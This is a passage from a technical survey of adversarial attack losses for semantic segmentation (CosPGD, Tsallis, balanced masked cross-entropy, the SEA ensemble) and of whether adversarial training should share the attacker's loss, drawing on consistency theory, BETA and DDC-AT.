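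Masks and SegPGD use only whether a pixel is correct. A pixel at 0.51 and one at 0.49 get very different weights, and a pixel that crosses the border changes its weight abruptly. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced this switch with the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and a vector that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The similarity simplifies to

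$$w_{\text{cos}} = \frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}$$

which is close to 1 for a confident correct pixel and close to 0 for a confident wrong one. Because it doesn't depend on a label being right or wrong, the same weight also works for tasks such as optical flow, where a model predicts how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

Agnihotri and colleagues multiply this weight by the cross-entropy and take the gradient of the product. With one rival class, the product is highest when the true-class probability is about 0.4. An attacker who followed this method literally would therefore raise a pixel's true-class probability from 0.1 towards 0.4, even though the attack is meant to lower it. The attacker can avoid this by treating the weight as a constant within each step.

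Croce and colleagues get a smooth weight from a different loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label by comparing each with the average of the two. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$w_{\text{JS}} = \frac{p_y}{2}\,\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}$$

and this factor goes to 0 as $p_y$ does. In image classification that would be a serious flaw, because an attacker would get almost no gradient from a confident wrong prediction, for instance when trying to steer the model to a particular class. In segmentation it turns the attacker's attention to the other pixels without any mask.

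The Tsallis cross-entropy, which Matyasko and colleagues use, has a parameter $q$ that lets the attacker choose the shape of the weight. For $q \neq 1$,

$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial p_y}$$

so the weight on the ordinary gradient is $p_y^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1 the weight becomes 1 everywhere and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q=0$ the loss is simply $1-p_y$. Averaged over the image, that is a smooth version of the share of wrong pixels.

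Multiplying the earlier lower bound by the squared weight gives a quantity proportional to $p_y^{2(1-q)}(1-p_y)^2$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} = \frac{1}{1-p_y} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_y^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

A pixel has the most influence at this confidence, which is 0.75 for $q=-2$, 0.5 for $q=0$ and 0 for $q=1$. Strictly, the formula gives the peak of a lower bound, but the exact gradient peaks at the same point when one other class has all the remaining probability.

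The table compares the two example pixels under each loss. A pixel's influence is the length of the gradient on its scores, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The calculation assumes one rival class and holds the CosPGD weight constant. PGD keeps only the sign of the final gradient, so only the ratio between the two pixels' influences in each row matters.

| Attack loss | Influence of the correct pixel (0.9) | Influence of the wrong pixel (0.1) |
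|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| DAG | 1 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last step | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 0.108 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.0009 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

CosPGD and the Tsallis loss with $q=0$ both remove the ninefold imbalance of cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon loss reduces it to about three to one. The influence of the Jensen-Shannon loss peaks at a probability of about 0.32, very near the 0.33 peak of the Tsallis loss with $q=0.5$, and Matyasko and colleagues' results for these two losses are often nearly the same.

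The finished attack, TsallisPGD, raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 over a single run. At the start, the correctly classified pixel in the table has 81 times the influence of the misclassified one. Their influence becomes equal when $q$ reaches 0, two thirds of the way through the run, whereas with SegPGD this happens one fifth of the way through. Both attacks end close to plain cross-entropy, which helps keep misclassified pixels misclassified.

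### Weighting classes to lower mIoU

All these weights depend on how confident the model is, and none depends on which class a pixel belongs to. They are therefore designed to lower pixel accuracy. An attacker who wants to lower mIoU also has to deal with pixel counts that evaluators pool over the whole test set. Croce and colleagues got around this with an upper bound. For a class $c$ with $N_c = TP_c + FN_c$ true pixels in the test set, dropping the false positives from the denominator can only raise the fraction:

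$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FP_c+FN_c} \;\le\; \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c} = \frac{TP_c}{N_c}$$

The last fraction is the accuracy on class $c$. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and splitting each count into the true positives $TP_{ci}$ of the individual images $i$, gives

$$\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_c}{N_c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{ci}}{N_c}$$

So mIoU is at most the class-balanced accuracy. Because that accuracy is a sum over images, the attacker can lower it one image at a time by giving every correct pixel of class $c$ the weight $1/N_c$. Since the task loss is one minus mIoU, an upper bound on mIoU gives a lower bound on the loss. As with Houdini, a lower bound is useful to an attacker because the loss must be at least as high as the bound.

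Adding this weight to the masked loss gives the balanced masked cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{MCE-Bal}} = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}(m_a = y_a)\; L_{\text{CE}}$$

Croce and colleagues take $N_y$ from the training images so that the attack uses no test-set information. In the 100-pixel image with 90 background and 10 object pixels, each object pixel gets nine times the weight of a background pixel. Unlike Houdini's factor, these weights change the direction of the gradient, so the metric affects the perturbation.

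The table shows how a robustly trained PASCAL VOC model performs under 300-step attacks. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent. Without an attack, the model scores 92.7 and 75.9.

| Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
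| Masked | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced masked | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |

At a budget of 8/255, the balanced loss leaves 77.4% accuracy and 38.4% mIoU, while SegPGD leaves 74.2% and 41.4%. SegPGD therefore does more damage to accuracy, and the balanced loss does more damage to mIoU. The clearest evidence that the class weights cause this difference comes from an otherwise identical masked loss without them, which leaves 74.0% accuracy and 40.6% mIoU. Adding the weights makes the attack 3.4 points weaker on accuracy and 2.2 points stronger on mIoU. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of any single attack in 15 of 18 combinations of model and budget.

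At 4/255, however, it is the weakest of the five attacks even on mIoU. A likely reason is that the bound ignores false positives. In the 100-pixel image, changing one object pixel to background in a perfect prediction lowers mIoU by 0.055. Changing one background pixel to object lowers it by 0.051, because the false positive reduces the object's IoU. The two errors do almost the same damage, yet the balanced loss gives the background pixel one ninth of the object pixel's weight. Errors on the large background class are often the easiest to cause, so an attacker with a small budget may do more damage by targeting them.

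Whether the masked or Jensen-Shannon loss does more damage also depends on the attack budget. The Jensen-Shannon loss leaves lower accuracy at 4/255, but the masked loss leaves much lower accuracy at 12/255. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, most misclassified pixels stay close to the decision boundary and easily flip back, so ignoring them is risky. With a large budget, they are far past the boundary, so the attacker can safely concentrate on pixels that are still classified correctly.

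### SEA, a test that combines three losses

Since no loss was best everywhere, Croce and colleagues combined three in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). SEA runs a 300-step attack with each of the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses, then reports the worst result for the model. Each attack uses APGD, a version of PGD that adapts the step size to the attack's progress.

Each run starts with a larger budget than the test allows. For a test at 8/255, the first 90 steps use 16/255, the next 90 use 12/255 and the last 120 use 8/255. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack clips the perturbation to the new limit and continues. Croce and colleagues introduced this because attacks at a fixed budget sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss. Larger budgets eventually brought accuracy to zero, which suggested that the gradients were informative and a better starting point could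 help. With the same total number of steps, the shrinking budget beat one long run and three restarts in almost every case, most clearly at 12/255.

The worst accuracy is easy to find, since the evaluator takes the most damaging of the three attacks for each image. For mIoU, changing the attack on one image changes the pooled counts for all of them. The PASCAL VOC validation set has 1,449 images, so there are $3^{1449}$ possible combinations, roughly $10^{691}$. SEA uses a greedy search instead:

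1. Assign every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set.
2. Go through the images in random order and switch an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU.
3. Repeat until a full pass brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

The search can stop before it finds the worst combination, so the true worst-case score for these three attacks may be lower than the reported score.

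On the hardened PASCAL VOC model at 8/255, SEA reduces mIoU to 34.6%, compared with 38.4% for the best single attack. Little of this gain depends on the balanced loss. The masked and Jensen-Shannon losses reduce mIoU to 40.6% and 41.3% on their own, but to 35.2% when the greedy search selects between them for each image. Adding the balanced loss lowers it by only another 0.6 points. On this model, an evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit of aiming at mIoU by choosing the best attack for each image, even with losses that don't target mIoU. But the search needs all the test images at once, so an attacker who sees one image at a time can't use it, though they can still use the balanced loss.

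### Which loss comes out ahead?

Published comparisons disagree, partly because their results depend on more than the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues found CosPGD clearly stronger than SegPGD. On an ordinary DeepLabV3 model trained on PASCAL VOC, cross-entropy reduced mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD almost to 0. In their example images, 40 steps of cross-entropy or SegPGD turned most of the picture into one class, so the region that truly belonged to that class was still labelled correctly. CosPGD changed the labels in that region too. However, Gu and colleagues had already reached 2.9% on a DeepLabV3 model with plain cross-entropy, using the same budget and step size. Differences between trained models can evidently be about as large as the improvement that Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to SegPGD's loss.

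Croce and colleagues found the opposite order, with SegPGD leaving lower accuracy than CosPGD in all 18 of their settings. They had to write their own versions of both attacks, and they describe the CosPGD weight with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax. This difference could matter a great deal. If a pixel's true class has a score of 8, a rival class has 12 and the other scores are very low, softmax gives the pixel a weight of about 0.02. The sigmoid gives it about 0.71, because both scores are so high that their sigmoids are nearly 1, so the misclassified pixel keeps most of its influence.

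They also ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD steps but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget, so part of the improvement they report over the older attacks comes from the optimiser. When Matyasko and colleagues ran SegPGD with the same optimiser, it left 39.1% mIoU on what appears to be the same hardened model at 8/255. That accounts for most of the drop from 41.4% to the 38.4% left by the balanced loss.

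Matyasko and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of the losses themselves, since they used APGD, the shrinking budget and 300 steps with every loss. They tested seven models at three budgets each and ranked the six attacks from 1 (strongest) to 6 in each of the 21 settings.

| Attack loss | Average rank on accuracy | Average rank on mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
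| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 settings on accuracy and 13 on mIoU. CosPGD ranks above SegPGD here, as its designers had claimed. Average ranks don't show the size of the differences, though, which are often small among the leading attacks. On a hardened Cityscapes model at 0.5/255, cross-entropy left accuracy at 42.2%, while the masked loss left it at 26.2%, CosPGD at 27.1% and TsallisPGD at 27.3%. Replacing cross-entropy with any of these three makes far more difference than which of them is used.

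Matyasko and colleagues also tested six fixed values of $q$, from −3 to 1, and none was best in every case. On the same Cityscapes model, $q=-2$ gave the lowest accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255, and $q=-1$ gave the lowest at the two larger budgets. The values that gave the lowest mIoU at the three budgets were 0, −1 and 0, so the best $q$ depends on the metric as well as the budget. They chose the sweep from −2 to 1 out of six candidates on separate validation images, then used it unchanged in all 21 settings.

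An ensemble can do more damage than the sweep. Using SEA's selection method to combine runs at several fixed values of $q$ beat the best single value in every setting tested. On the Cityscapes model at 1/255, the ensemble reduced accuracy to 2.0%, while the best single value reduced it to 4.1%. The sweep also reduced accuracy to 4.1% in the main comparison, but it needs only one run.

It is unclear whether TsallisPGD is the best single attack on mIoU, because its evaluation did not include the balanced loss or SEA as baselines and compared only losses that treat all classes alike. On the hardened PASCAL VOC model at 8/255, it left 39.0% mIoU, slightly more than the 38.4% that Croce and colleagues reported for the balanced loss. Nothing in either method prevents an attacker from also multiplying the Tsallis loss by the class weights $1/N_y$.

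## Should a model be trained on the same loss that the attacker uses?

In the usual min-max formula for adversarial training, the learner and the inner attack that perturbs the images share a loss, typically cross-entropy. A developer could instead use an attacker's loss, such as Houdini or the balanced masked cross-entropy, for the inner attack, the learner, or both. Researchers have developed a good deal of theory about which losses suit a learner, but much less about which combination works best.

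### Attackers and defenders need opposite bounds

An attacker can prove damage with a high lower bound on the task loss, but a defender needs a low upper bound to prove safety. If an upper bound falls to 0.1, the task loss is at most 0.1. A small lower bound doesn't prove safety, because the task loss can be anywhere above it.

The class-balanced bound on mIoU has exactly this problem. It says that mIoU is at most the class-balanced accuracy, so for the task loss it reads

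$$1-\text{mIoU} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class $s$. Suppose a 1,000-pixel image has 10 object pixels, and a model finds all 10 but also labels 90 background pixels as object. Its accuracy is 100% on the object and 91% on the background, so the right-hand side is only 0.045. The object's IoU is $10/100 = 0.10$, mIoU is about 0.50, and the real task loss is about 0.50 too, eleven times the bound.

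Training on a masked loss would be worse still. Masked cross-entropy is zero at every misclassified pixel, so a model that gets every pixel wrong achieves the lowest possible loss. Minimizing it makes the model more confident on pixels it already classifies correctly but never corrects the wrong ones. That is tolerable in an attack, which aims to make pixels wrong, but it makes the loss useless for training.

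Houdini is also a lower bound on the task loss, so the task loss can be large even when Houdini is small. Suppose the rival is always the second-highest-scoring answer, and the model's top answer is badly wrong but the true answer ranks second. The rival is then the true answer, so its task loss is zero, which makes Houdini zero too.

When the rival is the model's own output, twice the Houdini loss is an upper bound on the task loss. This is because the output scores at least as high as the true answer, so the probability in Houdini's formula is at least 0.5. The bound also holds under the rule for pose attacks, because the predicted position of a missed joint is also the best-scoring position outside the PCKh radius. There is therefore some justification for training pose models to minimise Houdini. However, its gradient almost vanishes when a wrong answer scores far higher than the true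 answer, so the model would get very little correction from its most confident mistakes.

Cross-entropy is a much more natural choice. Since every wrong pixel adds at least $\log 2$ to the summed loss, dividing the average by $\log 2$ gives an upper bound on the share of wrong pixels:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(m_a \ne y_a) \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{\log 2}$$

Model A, the earlier example that misses all 10 object pixels out of 100, has an average cross-entropy of 0.09. The bound therefore allows at most 13% wrong pixels, compared with the actual 10%. The Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses also become upper bounds after rescaling, because they rise steadily as the true class's probability falls. For example, $1-p_y$ is at least 0.5 at every wrong pixel, so twice its average bounds the error. Some losses designed for attacks are therefore acceptable for training, but not the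 masked ones.

Squared error on heatmaps gives a similar bound for pose. If the network puts a joint outside the PCKh radius, the wrong cell must have at least as high a value as the true cell. The target is 1 at the true cell and nearly 0 at the wrong one, so the error is smallest when both cells have a value of 0.5, which gives $0.25+0.25=0.5$. Any missed joint therefore has a summed squared error of about 0.5 or more. But the bound is very loose, because raising every cell of a heatmap slightly can produce a much larger error without moving the predicted joint.

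These upper bounds apply to the perturbation where the developer measures the loss. PGD may miss the worst perturbation within the budget, so a low loss during adversarial training doesn't prove that the model is robust.

### What one wrong pixel costs in IoU

Cross-entropy bounds pixel error, but evaluators usually care more about mIoU. An upper bound on that task loss takes one line. For class $s$,

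$$1-\text{IoU}_s = \frac{FN_s+FP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s} \;\le\; \frac{FN_s+FP_s}{TP_s+FN_s} = \frac{FN_s+FP_s}{N_s}$$

The inequality holds because dropping the false positives makes the denominator smaller. Croce and colleagues drop the same term to get the attacker's bound, but this has the opposite effect because they drop it from IoU rather than from one minus IoU.

The same number of wrong pixels lowers IoU far more for a small class. Ten errors on a class with 10,000 pixels leave an IoU of at least 0.999. Ten errors on a 10-pixel object make the right-hand side 1, so the bound guarantees only that IoU is at least zero. IoU is zero if all ten errors are missed object pixels and 0.5 if all ten are false positives.

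Each wrong pixel counts twice, as a false negative for its true class $y_a$ and as a false positive for the predicted class $m_a$. Averaging over classes gives

$$1-\text{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a:\,m_a\neq y_a}\left(\frac{1}{N_{y_a}}+\frac{1}{N_{m_a}}\right)$$

with the sum running over all wrong pixels in the test set. A learner could turn this into a trainable loss by multiplying the cross-entropy of each pixel by the bracket and dividing by $\log 2$.

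These weights differ from the attacker's. In the image with 90 background and 10 object pixels, the bracket is $1/90+1/10$ for either kind of mistake, whereas the balanced attack loss gives a background pixel a weight of only $1/90$. A developer who copied the attacker's class weights into training would therefore put too little weight on background pixels that the model labels as object.

Even the right weights don't produce a useful guarantee for current models. The hardened PASCAL VOC model of Croce and colleagues mislabels 7.3% of pixels on clean images. Background takes up about three quarters of the labelled pixels in this kind of data, so the 20 object classes average about 1.25% each. If the defender knows only the total number of errors, the bound on the IoU loss for such a class is $7.3/1.25$, or nearly 6, which is useless because that loss can't exceed 1. The model's measured mIoU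 is 75.9% because the errors don't all fall on one class, but an attacker has some control over where they fall.

### What happens when the two losses differ

Generating attacks with a masked loss and training on them with cross-entropy makes sense if masked losses are good for attacks and cross-entropy is good for learning. But using two different losses removes a mathematical justification for the way adversarial training updates the weights.

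The worst-case loss depends on the weights $\theta$ in two ways. Changing $\theta$ changes the loss on a given perturbed image, and it also changes which perturbation is worst. The learner ignores the second effect and treats the perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when this is allowed. Let

$$\Phi(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

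If $L$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla \Phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. Intuitively, this works because a small shift in the perturbation barely changes the loss near a maximum.

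That stops being true when the attacker maximises a different loss. Write $\delta_A(\theta)$ for the perturbation that maximises the attack loss. Where it varies smoothly with the weights, the gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) + \left(\frac{\partial \delta_A}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y)$$

Adversarial training uses only the first term. The second term describes how the attacker's response to new weights affects the training loss. It is not necessarily small, because $\delta_A$ does not maximize $L$.

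A toy case with one weight $\theta$ and one perturbed value $\delta$ between −1 and 1 shows how training can fail when the attacker uses a different loss. Let the training loss be $2\delta-\theta$ and the attack loss $\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, which is highest at $\delta=\theta$. At $\theta=0.5$, the attacker picks $\delta=0.5$, and the training loss is 0.5. With $\delta$ held there, raising $\theta$ to 0.6 lowers the training loss to 0.4, so the learner takes that step. The attacker then moves to $\delta=0.6$, which raises the training loss to 0.6, above where it started. If the attacker maximised the training loss instead, it would pick $\delta=1$ both times, and the same step would lower the loss from 1.5 to 1.4.

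Only experiments can show how much this matters for real networks. The conditions of Danskin's theorem don't strictly hold for them even with a single loss, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum, several perturbations may reach the same maximum, and common networks have points where the gradient jumps. Using two losses therefore gives up a justification that was already approximate, but it allows an attack that is closer to the task loss.

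### Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the learner and the attacker should use different losses in image classification. In the usual formulation, the learner minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises, which makes training a zero-sum game. Cross-entropy suits the learner because it is an upper bound on classification error, but an attacker can raise it a long way without causing any mistakes.

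Their example of this failure also applies to a single pixel with 21 classes. If the true class has a probability of 0.05 and the other 20 have 0.0475 each, the prediction is correct, but the cross-entropy is 3.0. If the true class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who could reach either state and maximised cross-entropy would choose the first, where the prediction is still correct.

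Robey and colleagues give the attacker the score margin instead. With $f_j$ as the score of class $j$, training becomes a two-level problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\; L_{\text{CE}}(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{j\neq y}\; \left[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

The lower level exactly restates the attacker's problem. If the largest margin is positive, the attacker has found a misclassified image; otherwise, no perturbation within the budget can cause a mistake. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

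The resulting attack, BETA (best targeted attack), targets each wrong class in turn. It takes a fixed number of gradient steps to raise that class's margin, projecting the perturbation back into the allowed budget after each step. After trying every wrong class, it keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training minimizes the cross-entropy on images perturbed this way. On CIFAR10, which has 10 classes, a 10-step version needs 90 gradient computations per image, 10 for each wrong class, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD.

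Robey and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR10 at a budget of 8/255. The table compares BETA with PGD and two other adversarial training methods, TRADES and MART. It gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and under APGD, which was generally the strongest of their test attacks or close to it. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, and "last" is the checkpoint from the end of training.

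| Training method | Clean, best | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

At their best checkpoints, 10-step BETA and PGD have almost the same accuracy under attack, and BETA does better on clean images. Giving up Danskin's theorem therefore did no visible harm here, but it added little robustness. The difference is larger at the end of training because PGD models show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as training continues. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the PGD model's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end of training, while the 10-step BETA model's fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. Robey and colleagues conclude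 that the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error causes robust overfitting. One network on one dataset is weak evidence for that, and their 20-step model still lost 1.3 points.

As a test attack, 30-step BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine leading CIFAR10 models. It never beat a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument as a chapter, still for classification.

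The exact restatement is impractical for segmentation, because one perturbation has to work on every pixel and each pixel has its own choice of rival class. With 21 classes and 100,000 pixels, BETA would have to try $20^{100{,}000}$ target maps. Adding up the margins, as the DAG attack does, avoids this search, but the sum doesn't measure how many pixels are wrong. If one perturbation gives three pixels margins of 5, −1 and −1, the sum is 3 and one pixel is wrong. If another gives each pixel a margin of 0.5, the sum is only 1.5, but all three are wrong.

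### Does minimising a surrogate loss still work under attack?

If an upper bound on the error never gets close to zero, the bound alone doesn't guarantee that minimizing it leads to the lowest achievable error. A surrogate loss with this guarantee is called consistent, which means that any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error that approaches its minimum.

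A consistent surrogate loss helps a learner who minimizes it, but an attacker who increases it won't necessarily increase the task loss. Cisse and colleagues suggest that the attacker can expect to do so, but cross-entropy is a counterexample. It is consistent for ordinary classification, yet it can rise from 0.71 to 3.0 while a wrong prediction becomes right.

Most of the theory deals with two labels, +1 and −1. The model gives each input a score and uses the score's sign as the predicted label. The loss is $h(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the score times the true label. Without attacks, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The two-class version of cross-entropy, $h(\alpha)=\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, meets this condition.

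Attacks change this, because the loss at one input now depends on the scores at all the inputs within the attack budget. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) showed that the worst-case versions of convex losses, which adversarial training normally uses, fail even a weaker test than consistency, called calibration, for several simple families of models. Calibration examines one input at a time, and the paper also showed that it does not guarantee consistency under attack. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama had claimed that calibration does guarantee this in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), but later corrected the claim.

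Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, then proved that no convex loss can be consistent under attack. They also warned that earlier papers had treated a score of exactly zero differently from the classic definition, which could make their results inaccurate. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settled the matter for models that can be any measurable function. A loss is consistent under attack for all data distributions if and only if

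$$\inf_\alpha \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(\alpha)+h(-\alpha)\right] < h(0)$$

A convex loss can't satisfy this, because its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value in the middle.

In their counterexample, every input in a small ball is equally likely to have either label, and the attacker's budget is large enough to move any input to any other. A model that scores every input 0 always predicts the same label and is wrong half the time, which is the best possible error rate. Another model gives a score of 0.01 to the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move the input to a point whose score has the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. But the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

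Losses that pass the test are high for scores near zero. One is the $\rho$-margin loss, which is 1 for any wrong prediction and falls linearly to 0 as the score rises to a margin $\rho$. Its average at $\rho$ and $-\rho$ is 0.5, while its value at zero is 1. Houdini's probability factor fails because its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always add up to 1, so their average equals its value at zero, 0.5. It would pass if the true answer had to lead by some fixed margin before the probability fell to 0.5.

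These results are probably less damaging for cross-entropy than they sound. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) points out that the known counterexamples relied on a single, atypical distribution. According to Frank's summary of the result in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), cross-entropy remains consistent for data spread smoothly over the input space if the best possible robust classifier is essentially unique. This means that any two best classifiers differ only in regions that could take either label without raising the error.

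Frank also shows how fast the error falls. If some classifier can resist every allowed attack without error, then

$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst-case surrogate loss}}{h(0)}$$

For cross-entropy, $h(0)=\log 2$, so this is the earlier pixel bound applied to the worst perturbation. Where some error is unavoidable, losses that pass the Frank and Niles-Weed test still have a linear guarantee. For the $\rho$-margin loss, a model whose surrogate loss is within 0.01 of its minimum has an error within 0.02 of the minimum error.

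### Robust training for structured outputs

An older line of work did analyse robust training for structured prediction, with linear models. A structural support vector machine scores each possible output $\tilde{y}$ as $w\cdot\phi(x,\tilde{y})$, where $\phi$ is a fixed set of features, and typically minimises the structured hinge loss:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max_{\tilde{y}}\left[\ell(\tilde{y},y)+w\cdot\phi(x,\tilde{y})\right]-w\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

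This expression is an upper bound on the task loss $\ell(\hat{y},y)$ because the model's output $\hat{y}$ is one of the candidates and scores at least as high as the true output $y$. Unlike cross-entropy, it contains the task loss itself, which can be one minus IoU.

Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, asked what happens when an adversary can perturb the features. They proved that robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with an extra penalty on the weights. A simple case shows why. If the adversary can change the difference between two outputs' features by any vector $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, the most this can add to the loss is

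$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\Delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35$. The learner can add this penalty to the loss without running an attack. Torkamani and Lowd derived such penalties for ellipsoidal and polyhedral perturbation sets. Their models outperformed ordinary ones on real data when the test data had drifted from the training data.

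In this setting the attacker and the learner can share one loss, because that loss bounds the task loss from above and its worst case has a formula. Deep networks have no such formula, because a change of 8/255 to the pixels passes through many nonlinear layers, and its effect on the features depends on the image and on weights that change during training. Finding the maximising output $\tilde{y}$ is also hard for mIoU, as it is in direct loss minimisation.

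The consistency theorems make other assumptions that do not hold for segmentation and pose models. They assume that the learner can choose any function and reach the minimum of the loss, but a real network has a fixed architecture and its training stops short of the minimum. They also assume that the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by proving bounds for restricted families of models, and it covers more than two classes. Its smooth losses for adversarial training outperformed TRADES in experiments. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) deals with smooth losses for classification and structured prediction, and with linear rates like those in Frank's bounds.

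But the theorems on adversarial attacks, from Awasthi and colleagues to Frank, concern one label per input. A segmentation attacker has to choose one perturbation for all the pixels, and the perturbation that is worst for one pixel may leave another correct. Treating each pixel as its own classification problem gives a valid upper bound on the total error, but it assumes the attacker can use a different perturbation for every pixel. The theorems also count every mistake equally, while how much a wrong pixel lowers mIoU depends on the sizes of the true and predicted classes and on the other errors. For pose, many heatmap cells lie within the PCKh radius and count as correct, so a theorem about recovering one exact label uses a stricter standard than the metric.

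## What has adversarial training achieved for segmentation models?

The consistency theorems don't cover segmentation, so the evidence for adversarial training of segmentation models is experimental. Researchers have published five main recipes since 2021. SegPGD-AT, RP-PGD-AT and EroSeg-AT replace the usual inner attack with one designed for segmentation. DDC-AT and PIR-AT keep a plain cross-entropy attack, but DDC-AT changes how the network handles fragile pixels and PIR-AT changes the initial weights. So far, designing the inner attack for segmentation has usually added a few points of mIoU at most, while the number of attack steps and the initial weights have mattered far more.

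### Sending fragile pixels to a separate branch

In *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2021), Xu, Zhao and Jia looked for a form of adversarial training that wouldn't ruin performance on clean images. Their baseline fills half of each training batch with clean images and half with perturbed ones. The attack that produces the perturbed images takes three steps of BIM, which is PGD started from the clean image, to raise the ordinary cross-entropy. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, each step changes a value by up to 0.01, and the total change is capped at 0.03, or 7.65/255.

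DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training) uses the same attack and the same mixed batches, but gives the network extra output branches during training:

1. The developer attacks the current model and notes which clean pixels get a different label after the attack.
2. A mask branch learns to recognise these fragile pixels.
3. The fragile clean pixels go to an auxiliary branch. All other clean pixels, and all perturbed ones, go to the main branch.
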